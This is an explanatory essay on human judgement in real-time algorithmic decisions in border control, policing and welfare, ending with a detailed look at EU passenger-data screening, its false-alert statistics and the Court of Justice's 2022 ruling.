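# Real-time algorithmic decisions in border control, policing and welfare, and the role of human judgement

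## What real-time decision-making is and what human judgement does in it

A real-time system produces output while the event it concerns is still under way, or as soon as new data come in, so that someone must act at once. Border agencies use these systems to screen passengers before they land, police forces use them to match faces in a crowd or locate gunfire, and benefit offices use them to recalculate payments when new earnings data arrive. Some rely on machine learning, in which a computer derives its rules from past cases, while others apply rules that a programmer wrote. Kazim and Tomlinson, in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, point out that many government systems now in use are only partly automated and have a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve, reject or change the output before it takes effect. Scholars of law and public administration have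 argued for decades about how much that person really decides.

### From data to action

An income tax return in the Netherlands goes through the same steps as a real-time decision, but more slowly. Employers and benefit agencies send in data on each person's earnings, and the tax authority puts the data on a pre-filled return for the taxpayer to check and sign. A computer then checks the return against a set of fraud risk rules. If no rule applies, the computer sets the tax due. If one does, an official examines the return by hand. A taxpayer who disagrees with the result can object and, if that fails, go to court. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that the computer settled about 90% of the 11 million returns filed each year. In a real-time system, these steps take seconds or minutes, and the official examines the case while a passenger is standing at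 the desk or a suspect is walking away.

Many systems produce a risk score, a number or category that ranks a person or case by the predicted likelihood of some outcome. Someone must then choose a threshold, the value a score must reach before the system raises an alert or changes its recommendation. An alert is a message to an official that a person or event has met the system's criteria. Suppose a benefit office scores 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. At a high threshold, the system flags 80 of the fraudulent claims and 3% of the honest ones, producing 377 alerts, of which 297 are false. If the office lowers the threshold to catch 90 of the fraudulent claims, and the share of honest claims flagged rises to 10%, staff must review 1,080 alerts, of which 990 are false. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides, before any official opens a file, how many innocent people will come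 under suspicion and roughly how much time staff will have to review each case.

Undoing a mistake can be a technical problem as well as a legal one. In the Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, staff could not delete the code for a decision the agency had withdrawn. They could only add a note that it was wrong, and other agencies used the same data for their own decisions.

### Where the official stands

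Discretion is an official's lawful freedom to choose whether and how to apply a rule or power to a particular person. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, surveys the word's other senses in law and the social sciences. How much discretion officials keep depends on which of three arrangements their agency has chosen.

In some agencies the system decides alone. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch speeding fines changed after 1990. A camera photographed the number plate, police clerks passed on the data, and a collection agency's computer issued the fine without anyone judging the case. Under the old procedure an officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine if a road sign had been missing, but the new law allowed neither. Discretion now lay with the people who wrote the law and the software,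 and a prosecutor looked at a case only if the driver appealed.

Elsewhere the system recommends and a person approves. The official can formally override the system, that is, decide against its recommendation, but this authority can be hard to use in practice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes Polish job centres where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories between 2014 and 2019. The categories determined how much help people got. Advisers could change a category, but they had excessive caseloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Durham, England, police officers deciding on custody or rehabilitation frequently followed a program that rated suspects as low, moderate or high risk. The EDPS, which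 oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people make under this kind of influence.

A system may also select whom an official examines. Zouridis and colleagues give the example of a police force that sends an officer to investigate when facial recognition cameras register an anomaly. The officer has full discretion over what to do on arrival but had no part in forming the suspicion. That loss of human judgement matters even if the officer makes every later choice, because the stop itself may harm the person. The EDPS notes that human assessment can come too late for suspects whom the police pick up because of a system's output and then release.

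Agencies often combine these arrangements. In 2014 a computer decided 77% of Dutch child benefit cases. Civil servants decided the rest, either because the system had flagged possible fraud or because the family had ties abroad and the database lacked the facts. *Is That Your Final Decision?* treats such selective automation, where only some people get a human decision-maker, as one of several difficulties in applying Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's rule on solely automated decisions.

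### Discretion at the counter and in the software

The question of how officials use their discretion predates these systems. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, argued that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens make policy, because they have wide latitude in how they do their work. A legislature may pass a welfare law, but the habits and shortcuts of the staff who apply it add up to what the state actually does. Even extensive rules do not remove this discretion. Police officers, for example, cannot arrest everyone they see breaking a law, so they have to choose whom to arrest.

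Lipsky thought governments could not get rid of this discretion even if they wanted to. The situations are too varied for written instructions, and the public wants compassion for unusual circumstances as well as impartiality. Discretion also lends the welfare state legitimacy, because it improves workers' opinion of themselves and leads clients to believe that workers can help them.

Lipsky also recognised that frontline workers with too many cases sort people into types, and at worst fall into favouritism and stereotyping. When New York State imposed mandatory life sentences on drug dealers, a district attorney brought lesser charges against addicts who had sold a dose of methadone. In 1968 the Boston housing authority tried to integrate its housing projects racially by adopting a rule that stopped staff from choosing which project applicants went to. Staff who wanted to go on favouring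 elderly white applicants stretched the exceptions for emergencies, and found some applicants' lost files but not others'. Anyone who wants to defend human judgement against computers has to account for both the mercy and the discrimination that discretion allowed.

Bovens and Zouridis describe how computers changed officials' work, mainly at the Dutch office for student grants. Officials there once knew many of the students personally and decided as they saw fit. A girl could get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department turned down a student who had arrived by car. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officers were pressing a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed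 in forms and the computer decided. Bovens and Zouridis call this a change from a street-level to a screen-level bureaucracy. They expected a system-level bureaucracy next, in which nobody handles routine cases and the system's designers are the core of the staff.

On their account, discretion moves to those designers, who have to fix the meaning of a statute's vague terms in code, for every applicant at once. The designers of the student grant system did this for travel expenses, and the administrative court rejected their reading. Automation also removed some sources of bias, since a computer does not look out of the window to see who has come by car. Research that Bovens and Zouridis cite found that decisions became legally much sounder when an expert system supported them fully. But such systems are rigid. They ignore any fact that has no field on the form, so people in different situations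 get the same treatment, which can be as arbitrary as a clerk's whim. Bovens and Zouridis proposed hardship clauses, parliamentary checks on software and public access to the decision rules.

In the research on expert systems, most errors occurred where the system gave incomplete support, because civil servants relied on it too much. Bovens and Zouridis suggest in a footnote that screen-level bureaucracy, which mixes the work of computers and clerks, may be the worst of their three types of bureaucracy from a constitutional point of view. Yet governments tend to present this mixture as the safe compromise.

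Their claim covered large agencies that apply if-then rules to thousands of cases, and in 2002 they left open whether it would hold for policing. Zouridis and colleagues later saw similar shifts in policing. They also report studies that complicate the thesis. In some agencies, inspectors found ways to keep their discretion despite the software, and in others discretion had become hidden but still existed. It is also not always possible to identify the designer who made a given choice. At the Dutch tax and child benefit agencies, the programs had grown over many years, and even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules in them.

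### What speed changes

Lipsky and the Dutch authors focused on who makes decisions. In *Decision Time*, Susser (2022) examines how quickly decisions are made and distinguishes four dimensions of algorithmic speed.

Duration is the time it takes to reach a judgement. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, instantly turns the answers to a long questionnaire into a score. But the conduct being judged also unfolds over time, and a quick verdict may come before the facts that would explain it exist. Timing is the moment at which the system intervenes. A speeding fine comes after the offence, while a breathalyser that stops a car from starting, which lawmakers have proposed for new vehicles, acts beforehand. A driver with an emergency then has nobody to explain the emergency to.

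Frequency is how often judgement takes place. An electronic ankle monitor checks whether someone has left a permitted area, and checking more often only makes it more exact. Susser argues that frequent checks change an assessment that draws on months or years of a person's record, such as a credit score or an estimate of the risk of reoffending. Constant rescoring turns it into a series of tripwires, with fewer chances to make up for a misstep. Lived time is the experience of the person judged. Susser speculates that people need time to understand a decision before they can accept it or fight it. Dutch child benefit changes automatically when a child turns six or twelve, and parents see the decision only if they ask. Most are probably glad to avoid the paperwork, but parents who never see a decision will not spot an error in it.

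Susser then names four consequences. Normative disruption happens when automation upsets an accepted norm about pace. US defendants have a constitutional right to a speedy trial, while Senate procedure is designed to slow lawmaking, so faster software may be welcome in a court but not in a legislature. Re-calibration is a change in the weight given to competing values. Citing the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, Susser reports that when Indiana automated welfare enrolment, the contract made call-centre response time a key performance measure and left out the accuracy of decisions. Displacement shifts a burden to another part of the process. After the Dutch student grant office automated its decisions, officials assessed an application only if the student objected, so students had to find the errors. Temporal fairness concerns who benefits from speed and who is harmed by it. Fast lanes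 at airport security and quicker visas are not equally available to all travellers. In Cook County, Illinois, black people made up 24% of the population and 67% of those on electronic monitors.

Susser disputes the belief that making a process faster changes only how long it takes, but does not hold that speed is always bad. A defendant may be in jail while the court deliberates, and some of the slow procedures that automation disrupts were already unjust.

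### What the person is there to add

Agencies that keep a human in the loop expect that person to supply context, such as why a claimant's income records conflict with what the claimant declared, and to be able to make an exception, as the Dutch prosecutor once did for the missing road sign. They also expect the official to question alerts, since any of them may be false, and to answer for the result by giving reasons to the person affected and, if necessary, to a court. The EDPS warns against using the official to deflect blame from the system.

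Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking or to miss what the system fails to report, works against all of this. Kazim and Tomlinson argue that an official who trusts a computer too much has in effect given up some discretionary judgement. Even a diligent official may feel less expert than the software, or fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct, and time pressure makes contrary evidence easier to overlook. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whom the EDPS quotes, described a deeper difficulty in 1983: engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working.

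Deliberation means weighing the reasons for and against a decision before taking it, and operators can do this only if their working conditions allow it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks whether operators have a maximum workload for each shift, whether they can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, whether the agency records and analyses every override, and whether more than one person independently reviews decisions with serious effects. Even under these conditions, human oversight cannot solve every problem. The EDPS advises that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, the agency should not use it until it has dealt with the underlying risks.

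## The critical argument about algorithms, speed and judgement

Much of the criticism of real-time systems comes from scholars who study borders and security. Their work makes several separate arguments, although it uses the vocabulary of continental philosophy and can read as one long complaint about machines. Fieldwork could refute the arguments that predict how officials will behave, but not those about what an algorithm is or what a government owes people.

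### Many possibilities, one number

Louise Amoore's *Doubtful Algorithms* begins with how a neural network produces its output. A neural network is a program that passes data through layers of simple calculations, each of which gives some inputs more weight than others. Its designers train it on past examples, which people have usually labelled with the right answer, by adjusting the weights until the outputs come close to the labels. A large network can have hundreds of millions of weights. At a border, it returns a single value between 0 and 1 for each traveller.

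Amoore, a political geographer at Durham University, interviewed people who design neural networks for border and immigration control. One of them "plays with" the model by changing the weights in a hidden layer and watching the risk scores move towards or away from a target, then takes the results to the uniformed border team in the next building. A small change in the weights can give a traveller a different score. Amoore also quotes a guide to anomaly detection that advises designers to set the threshold by balancing the wish to find every anomaly against the number of alarms staff can handle. The number of officers an agency employs may therefore affect who the system flags as suspicious.

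Amoore's argument has three steps. First, a model holds many weighted possibilities, and the people who build it know how easily the model could have turned out differently. Second, the model has to output a single number. Third, officials receive that number without the possibilities behind it, so the decision appears beyond doubt. The first two steps describe the technology and are true of almost any system that learns from data. The third is partly a claim about officials, which Amoore supports with a historical example rather than observations of officers using a score.

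The example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA told the official inquiry that the chance of a failed mission was 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry, said that at that rate a shuttle could fly every day for 300 years between accidents. He asked the engineers for their own estimates. Those who worked on the rocket seals said 1 in 25, and those who worked on the engines said 1 in 200. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the seals had warned NASA not to fly below 53°F. It was 28°F at launch. Managers had left temperature out of the decision because they thought the evidence was incomplete, and 24 earlier flights had ended safely.

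In the Challenger case, an overall figure hid doubts that the engineers could have explained to anyone who asked. But the engineers had spoken up and managers overruled them, so the case is better evidence about organisations that want to go ahead than about algorithms. An outside reviewer was also able to recover the doubts by having people write the odds of failure on slips of paper. Amoore accepts that this method would be hard to repeat with machine learning. Programmers would struggle to write down the odds that their piece of the software will fail when one algorithm acts on the output of another and designers use each error to tune the next version.

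A defender of risk scores could answer that every decision reduces a lot of information to a simple result. A jury can argue for days and then return a verdict of one or two words. A score of 0.6 at least shows some uncertainty, unlike a guilty verdict. On this view, the uncertainty is lost later, when someone applies a threshold and the officer's screen shows a red flag. An agency could instead choose to show the score, its error rate and the facts behind it. Officials also continue to interpret what they see. In the Dutch research, inspectors kept their discretion despite the software, and researchers who studied predictive policing found that forces adjusted the number of alerts to avoid overloading patrols.

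Some of the confusion comes from applying the word "doubt" to both algorithms and people. Dwyer and O'Grady introduce a review forum on Amoore's later book, in which the geographer Till Straube points out that Amoore often describes algorithms as if they reasoned like people, for instance as "full of doubt". A network has statistical uncertainty, which engineers can measure and display, while its designers may privately doubt whether the training data suit the task. A better screen would help an officer see the uncertainty, but the officer will learn of the designers' doubts only if someone writes them down or passes them on.

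### The person at the end of the chain

Governments usually answer such worries by promising a human in the loop. Amoore calls this human "an impossible figure". In live facial recognition, for example, police say the operator makes the real decision to stop someone, but the operator cannot see the weights and thresholds that brought this face to the screen and left out thousands of others. In *Securing with algorithms*, Amoore and Raley (2017) make the same point about intelligence analysts, who focus on the people and events that an algorithm has selected from a mass of data.

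Amoore and Raley also object to the idea that the last person in the chain makes the decision, because other people have already chosen the training data, the type of algorithm, the threshold and the way of checking the model before use. Amoore's *Cloud Ethics* (2020) extends the argument to robots that assist surgeons. According to a review by Jeffery (2021), Amoore thinks that surgeon and robot act together so closely that neither can be accountable alone. Amoore and Raley also have a philosophical objection to the picture of an independent individual who stands apart from machines and judges them. Following the literary scholar Katherine Hayles, they say that this picture only ever fitted the minority of people with the wealth and power to live that way.

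The argument about access is weaker than it seems, because an officer can check a face match without understanding the neural network that produced it. The officer can compare two photographs, ask for a name and look at an identity card. If a system rates a visitor as likely to overstay a visa, however, the officer cannot confirm or refute the prediction at the desk, because the event lies in the future. The officer can only look for other reasons to agree or disagree. Human review is therefore likely to work better for systems that identify people than for systems that forecast what people will do. In both cases, the reviewer sees only the people the system has selected and cannot notice anyone it missed.

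Many critics want to open the "black box" so that outsiders can inspect how a system works. McElroy notes in a review of *Cloud Ethics* that Amoore does not share this hope. Amoore wants people to remember that the model's account of the world is partial and uncertain. Straube observes that the book does not set out to supply a systematic method, so managers will not find a procedure in it. Pip Thornton, another contributor to Dwyer and O'Grady's forum, doubts that anyone can resist these systems while industries profit from identifying and targeting people. Amoore and Raley write that such systems are not inscrutable and that researchers can examine the calculations behind them, which leaves more room for ordinary scrutiny than the phrase "impossible figure" implies.

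### Many small steps

In *Algorithmic Reason*, Aradau and Blanke (2022) argue that algorithmic decisions come about through a long series of dull steps by people and machines, and they think talk of algorithms taking over decisions makes the process sound too dramatic. They compare these steps to the philosopher Günther Anders's account of the pilot who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Pressing the button took almost no effort, and the pilot never saw the bodies. Anders saw this as an extreme case of industrial work, in which each person performs a step so small that nobody can picture the result.

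Aradau and Blanke tested this by rebuilding a crime prediction system from CivicScape, a company that made software for police forces. CivicScape had published its code to answer charges of bias, but not its data, so they used the Chicago police department's public records of reported crime since 2001 and ran the analysis on their own computers. The software treats each crime as a point in an abstract space, with dimensions such as place and time, and an algorithm draws a boundary between regions of high and low crime. By trying different algorithms, they produced more than 100 versions of this boundary. The best version was right well over 85% of the time, but they could not fully justify its position. They also found it increasingly hard to tell what they had decided themselves and what the algorithm had produced.

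This is useful evidence that published code does not make a system easy to understand, but weaker evidence about responsibility, because two researchers at their own computers had no duty to record their choices or answer for them. Institutions regularly take responsibility for joint work. A hospital can answer for an operation involving a dozen people, and a law can make a police force liable for a wrongful stop regardless of who set the threshold. Whether responsibility gets lost among the small steps depends on whether a person or institution was made responsible in advance.

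Aradau and Blanke are sceptical about the usual ways of holding algorithms to account. One is to look for errors and correct them. In their example, a crowd of 10,000 people includes ten known thieves. A program that never raises an alert would be 99.9% accurate but would catch none of them. To catch the thieves, designers have to count a missed thief as worse than a false alert, and no technical standard determines how much worse. They argue that talk of fixing errors turns this political choice into routine maintenance and assumes that a system will be acceptable once it works. Another way is to add explanations to a system's output, for instance by highlighting the parts of a face that produced a match. Research they cite found that such pictures made designers trust a system too much.

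They are more interested in refusal. Guo Bing, a Chinese law professor, sued a safari park in Hangzhou that had replaced fingerprint checks with facial recognition. The courts told the park to delete Guo's facial data and repay the membership fee. Guo appealed to have the courts decide whether a zoo may demand a face scan at all. Correcting the system's errors would not have settled that question. Error correction still matters a good deal to the people whom a system misidentifies. After public criticism, Microsoft reported cutting its error rate for people with darker skin by up to 20 times.

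### Government that does not ask for reasons

The Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy has a more basic objection, which would apply even to a system that made no mistakes. Rouvroy developed the term "algorithmic governmentality" with Thomas Berns, according to the introduction to a seminar by Rouvroy and Stiegler. Governmentality is Michel Foucault's word for the ways authorities steer people's conduct, including methods gentler than command. In *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy (2013) describes a form of government that relies on correlations in data and disregards people's motives and what they say about themselves.

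Law, on this account, addresses people who can understand a rule and explain why they broke it. Profiling uses fragments smaller than a person, such as a ticket purchase, and patterns larger than a person, such as the habits of everyone who bought similar tickets. No one has to ask the individual for an explanation at any stage. If the authorities step in before anything has happened, there is no act to explain. People then lose the chance to defend themselves or to argue that the norm itself is wrong. Rouvroy contrasts profiling with benchmarking, which also reduces people's work to numbers but lets them negotiate, at least in principle, over what to measure.

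Rouvroy's argument is conceptual and deliberately sets aside whether the predictions are valid. But anyone deciding whether to use a system has to consider accuracy. A benefit office that always pays the right amount without asking claimants for reasons harms them less than one that listens and pays the wrong amount. Systems also ignored people's reasons before machine learning, as Dutch speed cameras did in the 1990s with a simple rule. But drivers know the speed limit, whereas a traveller picked out by a profile may never learn which behaviour counted, and so be unable to obey the norm or object to it.

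*The ghost in the legal machine* takes up Rouvroy's concept but argues that critique remains possible if lawyers make good use of the creative side of law. It also warns that algorithmic profiling can appeal to legal practitioners, who are short of time and money. Courts may therefore protect people from profiling less reliably than Rouvroy's contrast between law and algorithms implies.

### How good is the judgement that systems replace?

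A defence of human reasons is more convincing if officials use reasons well. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collect evidence that officials often do not. They distinguish bias, which is error that tends in one direction, from noise, which is unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. When they asked underwriters at an insurance company to price identical cases, the typical difference between two underwriters was 55%, while executives had expected about 10%. Among American judges who received asylum cases at random, one admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%.

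If accuracy is measured by the average squared error, bias and noise contribute in the same way:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a claimant owes a benefit office £500. One official calculates £400 and another £600. Their average is correct, so their bias is zero, but each is wrong by £100 and their average squared error is 10,000. A program that always calculates £560 has no noise and a bias of £60, so its squared error is 3,600. The program is better by this measure, but it overcharges every claimant who owes £500, and recalculating would give the same result. A claimant overcharged by one official might have reached the other on appeal. Squared error also counts an overcharge and an undercharge of the same size as equally bad, although a poor family would consider the overcharge worse.

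Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also recommend that several people assess a case independently, judge its parts separately, and hold back their overall impression until the end. These steps take time, so their evidence supports slower and more structured human judgement as well as automation. They do not conclude that machines should decide everything, but their evidence does mean that a flawed system should not be compared with an ideal official.

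But replacing officials with algorithms does not necessarily remove their bias. Aradau and Blanke recount a dispute over PredPol, a program that predicted where crimes would occur. In 2016 the data scientists Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated its use in Oakland, California, and compared drug arrests with public health data on drug use. In the simulation, the program reinforced the bias in the police records. PredPol's founders replied that police mostly use such tools for crimes that the public reports, because records of those crimes depend less on where officers patrol, and that the program's predictions were less discriminatory than existing police practice. Both sides treated the comparison with ordinary policing as something to measure, unlike much of the theoretical literature.

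### Risk scores and legal equality

In *Virtual Borders*, Van Den Meerssche (2021) examines what happens to equality when border agencies sort travellers by risk instead of by rule. The paper draws on two European pilot projects, iBorderCtrl and Tresspass, one of which announced a move away from an "old and outdated rule based" strategy. A rule states its criterion, such as nationality or a missing document, so a lawyer can check whether the law allows it. A system that learns from data groups people by correlations that can shift as new data arrive. Travellers may share a high score because of a combination of routes, bookings and past contacts that has no name and that none of them knows about. Van Den Meerssche calls the resulting differences in treatment "associative inequality".

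On this view, the usual legal protections therefore become less effective. Non-discrimination law depends on a recognisable ground such as race or sex, and the system may use none. Transparency rules work only if there is something intelligible to disclose. Keeley Crockett, one of the architects of iBorderCtrl, said of its lie detector that the final risk classifier alone had 4,900 rules and that "You can't explain it". Accountability requires a standard for judging the decision, but the system has helped to set that standard. The human reviewer becomes involved only at the end and has little information except the score.

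Van Den Meerssche also describes the case of Eyal Weizman, the director of the research group Forensic Architecture, who lost permission to enter the United States without a visa in February 2020. An officer at the American embassy in London told him that an algorithm had identified a security threat. The officer could not say what had triggered the algorithm and invited Weizman to help find out by supplying details of his past travel and contacts, but he refused.

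The claim about discrimination law is too broad. European law also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Courts and researchers can compare outcomes between groups without knowing how a score was produced. In a study that Aradau and Blanke cite, a team at the MIT Media Lab tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and up to 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A narrower version of the argument is still serious, because people who suffer because of an unnamed pattern belong to no protected group, will probably never find one another, and cannot easily complain together. The evidence for this comes mainly from pilot projects and strategy papers, so it shows what designers and officials hoped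 to build more than what happens at border posts.

### The argument from speed

Most of these objections would apply just as well to a slow algorithm. A separate tradition holds that speed itself changes who has power. The French theorist Paul Virilio argued in *Speed and Politics* (1977) that faster weapons leave less and less time for politics. In 1962, by Virilio's account, the superpowers had about fifteen minutes' warning of a nuclear attack, and Soviet missiles in Cuba threatened to cut the Americans' warning to thirty seconds. At some point leaders have no time left to decide, and an automatic response takes over. Few decisions about travellers or benefit claimants have such short deadlines, so the example shows where faster decisions could lead, but it doesn't show that welfare offices are heading there.

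In *Social Acceleration* (2005), the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa distinguishes faster technology, faster social change and a faster pace of everyday life, each of which speeds up the others. Democratic deliberation cannot keep up, because hearing people out and reaching agreement takes time, and takes longer as societies become more varied. Politics therefore falls behind what it is supposed to govern.

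In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the American political theorist William Scheuerman argues that the classic separation of powers gave each branch its own relation to time. Legislatures make general rules for the future and should do so slowly, courts judge what has already happened, and the executive deals with the present and can act quickly. When events move faster, statutes go out of date and court rulings come too late, so legislatures hand wide powers to the executive, the only branch that seems able to keep up. If officials are also too slow, real-time systems could shift power again within the executive by moving discretion from them to the software's designers, as Bovens and Zouridis described.

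Rouvroy sees value in the slowness and inefficiency of courts, which are usually the subject of complaint, because they give people time to appear in person, tell their story and dispute the rule. This is the closest link between the argument about reasons and the argument about speed. But delay also harms people, as Susser accepts, and a claimant waiting for money to buy food may prefer a quick answer to a thorough one.

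The sociologist Judy Wajcman disputes the idea that technology imposes its pace on everyone. In *Pressed for Time* (2015), she argues that people build their priorities about time into devices, and that the same device can hurry one person and free another. By the same reasoning, a government agency can calculate quickly and still delay the consequences. A benefit office could detect a mismatch in a second and give the claimant a month to respond before it cuts a payment. Police looking for a gunman do not have that option. Wajcman's argument therefore weakens the claim that speed inevitably crowds out judgement, and implies that agencies are answerable for haste they could have avoided.

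### Four claims to test

A risk score by construction leaves out most of the information that went into it. Whether the state wrongs people by never asking for their reasons, even when it treats them correctly, is a moral question, and evidence can show only how often this happens. The rest of the critics' case consists of four factual claims, which may be true of some agencies and not others.

1. Outputs hide doubt. The place to look is the official's screen and training. The claim is right if officials see a flag or a sum of money without its error rate or the data behind it, and wrong if they know how often the system fails and can see why it singled out this person.

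2. Officials react to suspicion instead of forming it. This would show in stops, arrests or investigations that begin with an alert and go ahead without independent grounds. Officers who regularly look into an alert and then do nothing would count against it, as long as the check takes place before the person suffers any harm.

3. Responsibility becomes hard to place. After a serious error, an inquiry or a court should be able to name the person or office that chose the rule, the data or the threshold, and somebody should have had to put things right. Failure to do so supports the claim only if blame was easier to assign under the old procedure.

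4. Speed removes the chance to contest. What matters is the interval between the output and its consequences, whether the person learned of the decision during it, and whether an objection could stop the process. If an agency had time to wait and chose not to, the fault lies with its procedure and not with the pace of events.

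## Airline passenger data and risk screening at European borders

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR) with the details it needs to sell the ticket and check the traveller in. An EU directive adopted in 2016 makes airlines send these records to the authorities for every flight between the EU and the rest of the world. Computers screen all the passengers, and officials review only those the computers flag. The officials usually have about a day before the passenger lands, far longer than a police officer has after a face match in a crowd, so European passenger screening shows what human review can do when time is not especially short.

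### From the booking to the police

A record contains the unverified information that the passenger or travel agent gave the airline, such as the travel dates, route, phone number, means of payment, seat and baggage. Airlines also collect advance passenger information, which comes mainly from the passport at check-in. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a review of the directive's first two years, governments wanted both because passport details help to find people the authorities are already looking for, while booking details may also point to people unknown to them.

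Airlines send passenger records to a passenger information unit 24 to 48 hours before departure, and again when boarding closes. Each participating country had to set up a unit for this purpose, and Germany's belongs to the Federal Criminal Police Office. Only the unit's staff may see the full collection of records, and they cannot search the airlines' own reservation systems.

The unit's computer compares each record with databases of wanted people and objects, including the Schengen Information System, which European police and border guards share, and Interpol's list of stolen and lost travel documents. The computer also applies "pre-determined criteria", which are rules describing a type of journey. A rule might pick out anyone who bought a ticket at the last moment, paid in cash and is flying a route that drug smugglers often use. Other warning signs that governments reported to the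 Commission include a route longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, and luggage that does not suit the length of the stay. Analysts derive the rules from earlier cases. In one country, criteria written after the arrest of several drug smugglers led to the arrest of a passenger previously unknown to the police who was carrying 4 kg of heroin.

An official at the unit must then review each alert individually. A watchlist alert may have been triggered by a passenger who only shares a name with a wanted person. If the official upholds the alert, the unit passes it to the police, customs or, in many countries, an intelligence service, which decides whether to meet the flight. The directive forbids these authorities from taking any decision that significantly affects a person based on the automated result alone.

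### How many alerts survive review

In 2019, according to the European Commission, the computers flagged 0.59% of all passengers, and the units passed on 0.11% after review. In 2018 the figures were 0.25% and 0.04%. For every million passengers, that gives:

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers the computers flagged | 2,500 | 5,900 |
| Passengers the units passed on | 400 | 1,100 |
| Passengers the reviewers cleared | 2,100 | 4,800 |
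| Share of flags that reviewers rejected | 84% | 81% |

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) concluded from the same document that at least five out of six flags had been wrong in both years. That is right for 2018 but slightly too high for 2019, when reviewers rejected about four in five. The Commission welcomed the figures because they meant that the police received data on only a tiny fraction of travellers. The CJEU was measuring errors as a share of flags, while the Commission was measuring transfers to the police as a share of all travellers. In 2019, roughly 1 in 170 passengers was flagged, and fewer than one in five of those flags gave the reviewing official something to pass on.

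The Commission warned that countries did not compile their statistics in a standard way. The totals also combine watchlist matches with matches to criteria, so they cannot show which method makes more mistakes. A passenger whom the unit passes on has not necessarily done anything wrong. *Passenger data at German police* (2021) reports a figure from later in the process. According to Germany's interior ministry, police took measures against 5,347 people whom the unit had identified in 2020, though a police measure is not a conviction.

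The Commission relied partly on individual successes. In one case, passenger data showed that three children were flying out of Europe alone. The authorities at their destination checked the person waiting for them, who turned out to be a convicted sex offender. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, replied that a small number of cases had to be weighed against the mass of data that governments were processing. It also doubted whether the police had needed booking data to identify the suspect in one of the cases. The Commission accepted that investigators often cannot separate the contribution of passenger data from that of other evidence. The cases show that screening sometimes works, but they cannot be used to estimate how often.

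### Why a search for rare offenders produces so many false alerts

Most alerts would be false even if the system were very good, because serious offenders are so rare among air passengers. Suppose a million people fly and 100 of them are serious offenders. A system flags 90 of the offenders and only 0.5% of everyone else. Since 0.5% of everyone else is about 5,000 people, the system produces 5,090 alerts, of which 1.8% are correct. In general:

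share of alerts that are correct = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of passengers who are offenders, c is the share of offenders the system flags, and f is the share of other passengers it flags. In the example, p is 0.0001, c is 0.9 and f is 0.005.

Catching all 100 offenders would raise the share of correct alerts only to 2%, and halving f, the share of innocent passengers flagged, would raise it to 3.5%. For half of the alerts to be correct, the system could flag no more than about one innocent passenger in 11,000. Searching a smaller group helps much more. If investigators learn that all 100 offenders will be on flights carrying 10,000 people, the original error rates produce 90 correct alerts and about 50 false ones. This is a good statistical reason to apply narrow criteria to particular routes, although smugglers who notice can change their route.

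Human review removes many false alerts, but most of the people it passes on to the police may still be innocent. Suppose the reviewers in the example keep 90% of the real offenders and clear 80% of the innocent passengers. They pass on 81 offenders and 1,000 innocent people. These 1,081 people make up 0.11% of all passengers, the same proportion that European units passed on in 2019, and more than nine in ten of them are innocent. The 0.11% figure therefore doesn't show how many of the people passed on in 2019 were innocent. The share may have been much lower than in the example, especially for watchlist matches, where a reviewer can often settle whether two records belong to the same person.

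A unit relies on the police to learn what happened after each alert. In some countries the police told the units little, for reasons the Commission lists as confidentiality, data protection and open investigations.

How much a false alert harms a passenger depends on when someone catches it. If the unit clears the passenger, an official has read about their journey, but nobody stops them and they will probably never know. If the alert reaches the airport, police may be waiting for them at the gate.

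### What the Court of Justice required

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged Belgium's law on passenger data, and the Belgian Constitutional Court asked the CJEU whether the directive respected the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. In June 2022 (case C-817/19), the CJEU called the system a "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance regime, but upheld the directive on condition that governments interpret it much more narrowly than many had.

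The Court reasoned that the false alerts made the system less suitable for fighting crime but not useless, since it had already identified some dangerous passengers. The system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check that follows. The legal justification for screening everybody would therefore be much weaker without effective reviewers.

The Court ruled that, in automated searches, units may compare passengers only with databases of people and objects that the authorities are seeking or have placed under alert. They may not use bookings to mine the data that intelligence agencies hold. The searches must target terrorism or serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel. A country may screen all flights within the EU only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. The screening must last for a limited period,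 and a court or independent body must be able to review the decision. Without such a threat, the country must limit screening to particular routes, travel patterns or airports and have grounds for choosing them.

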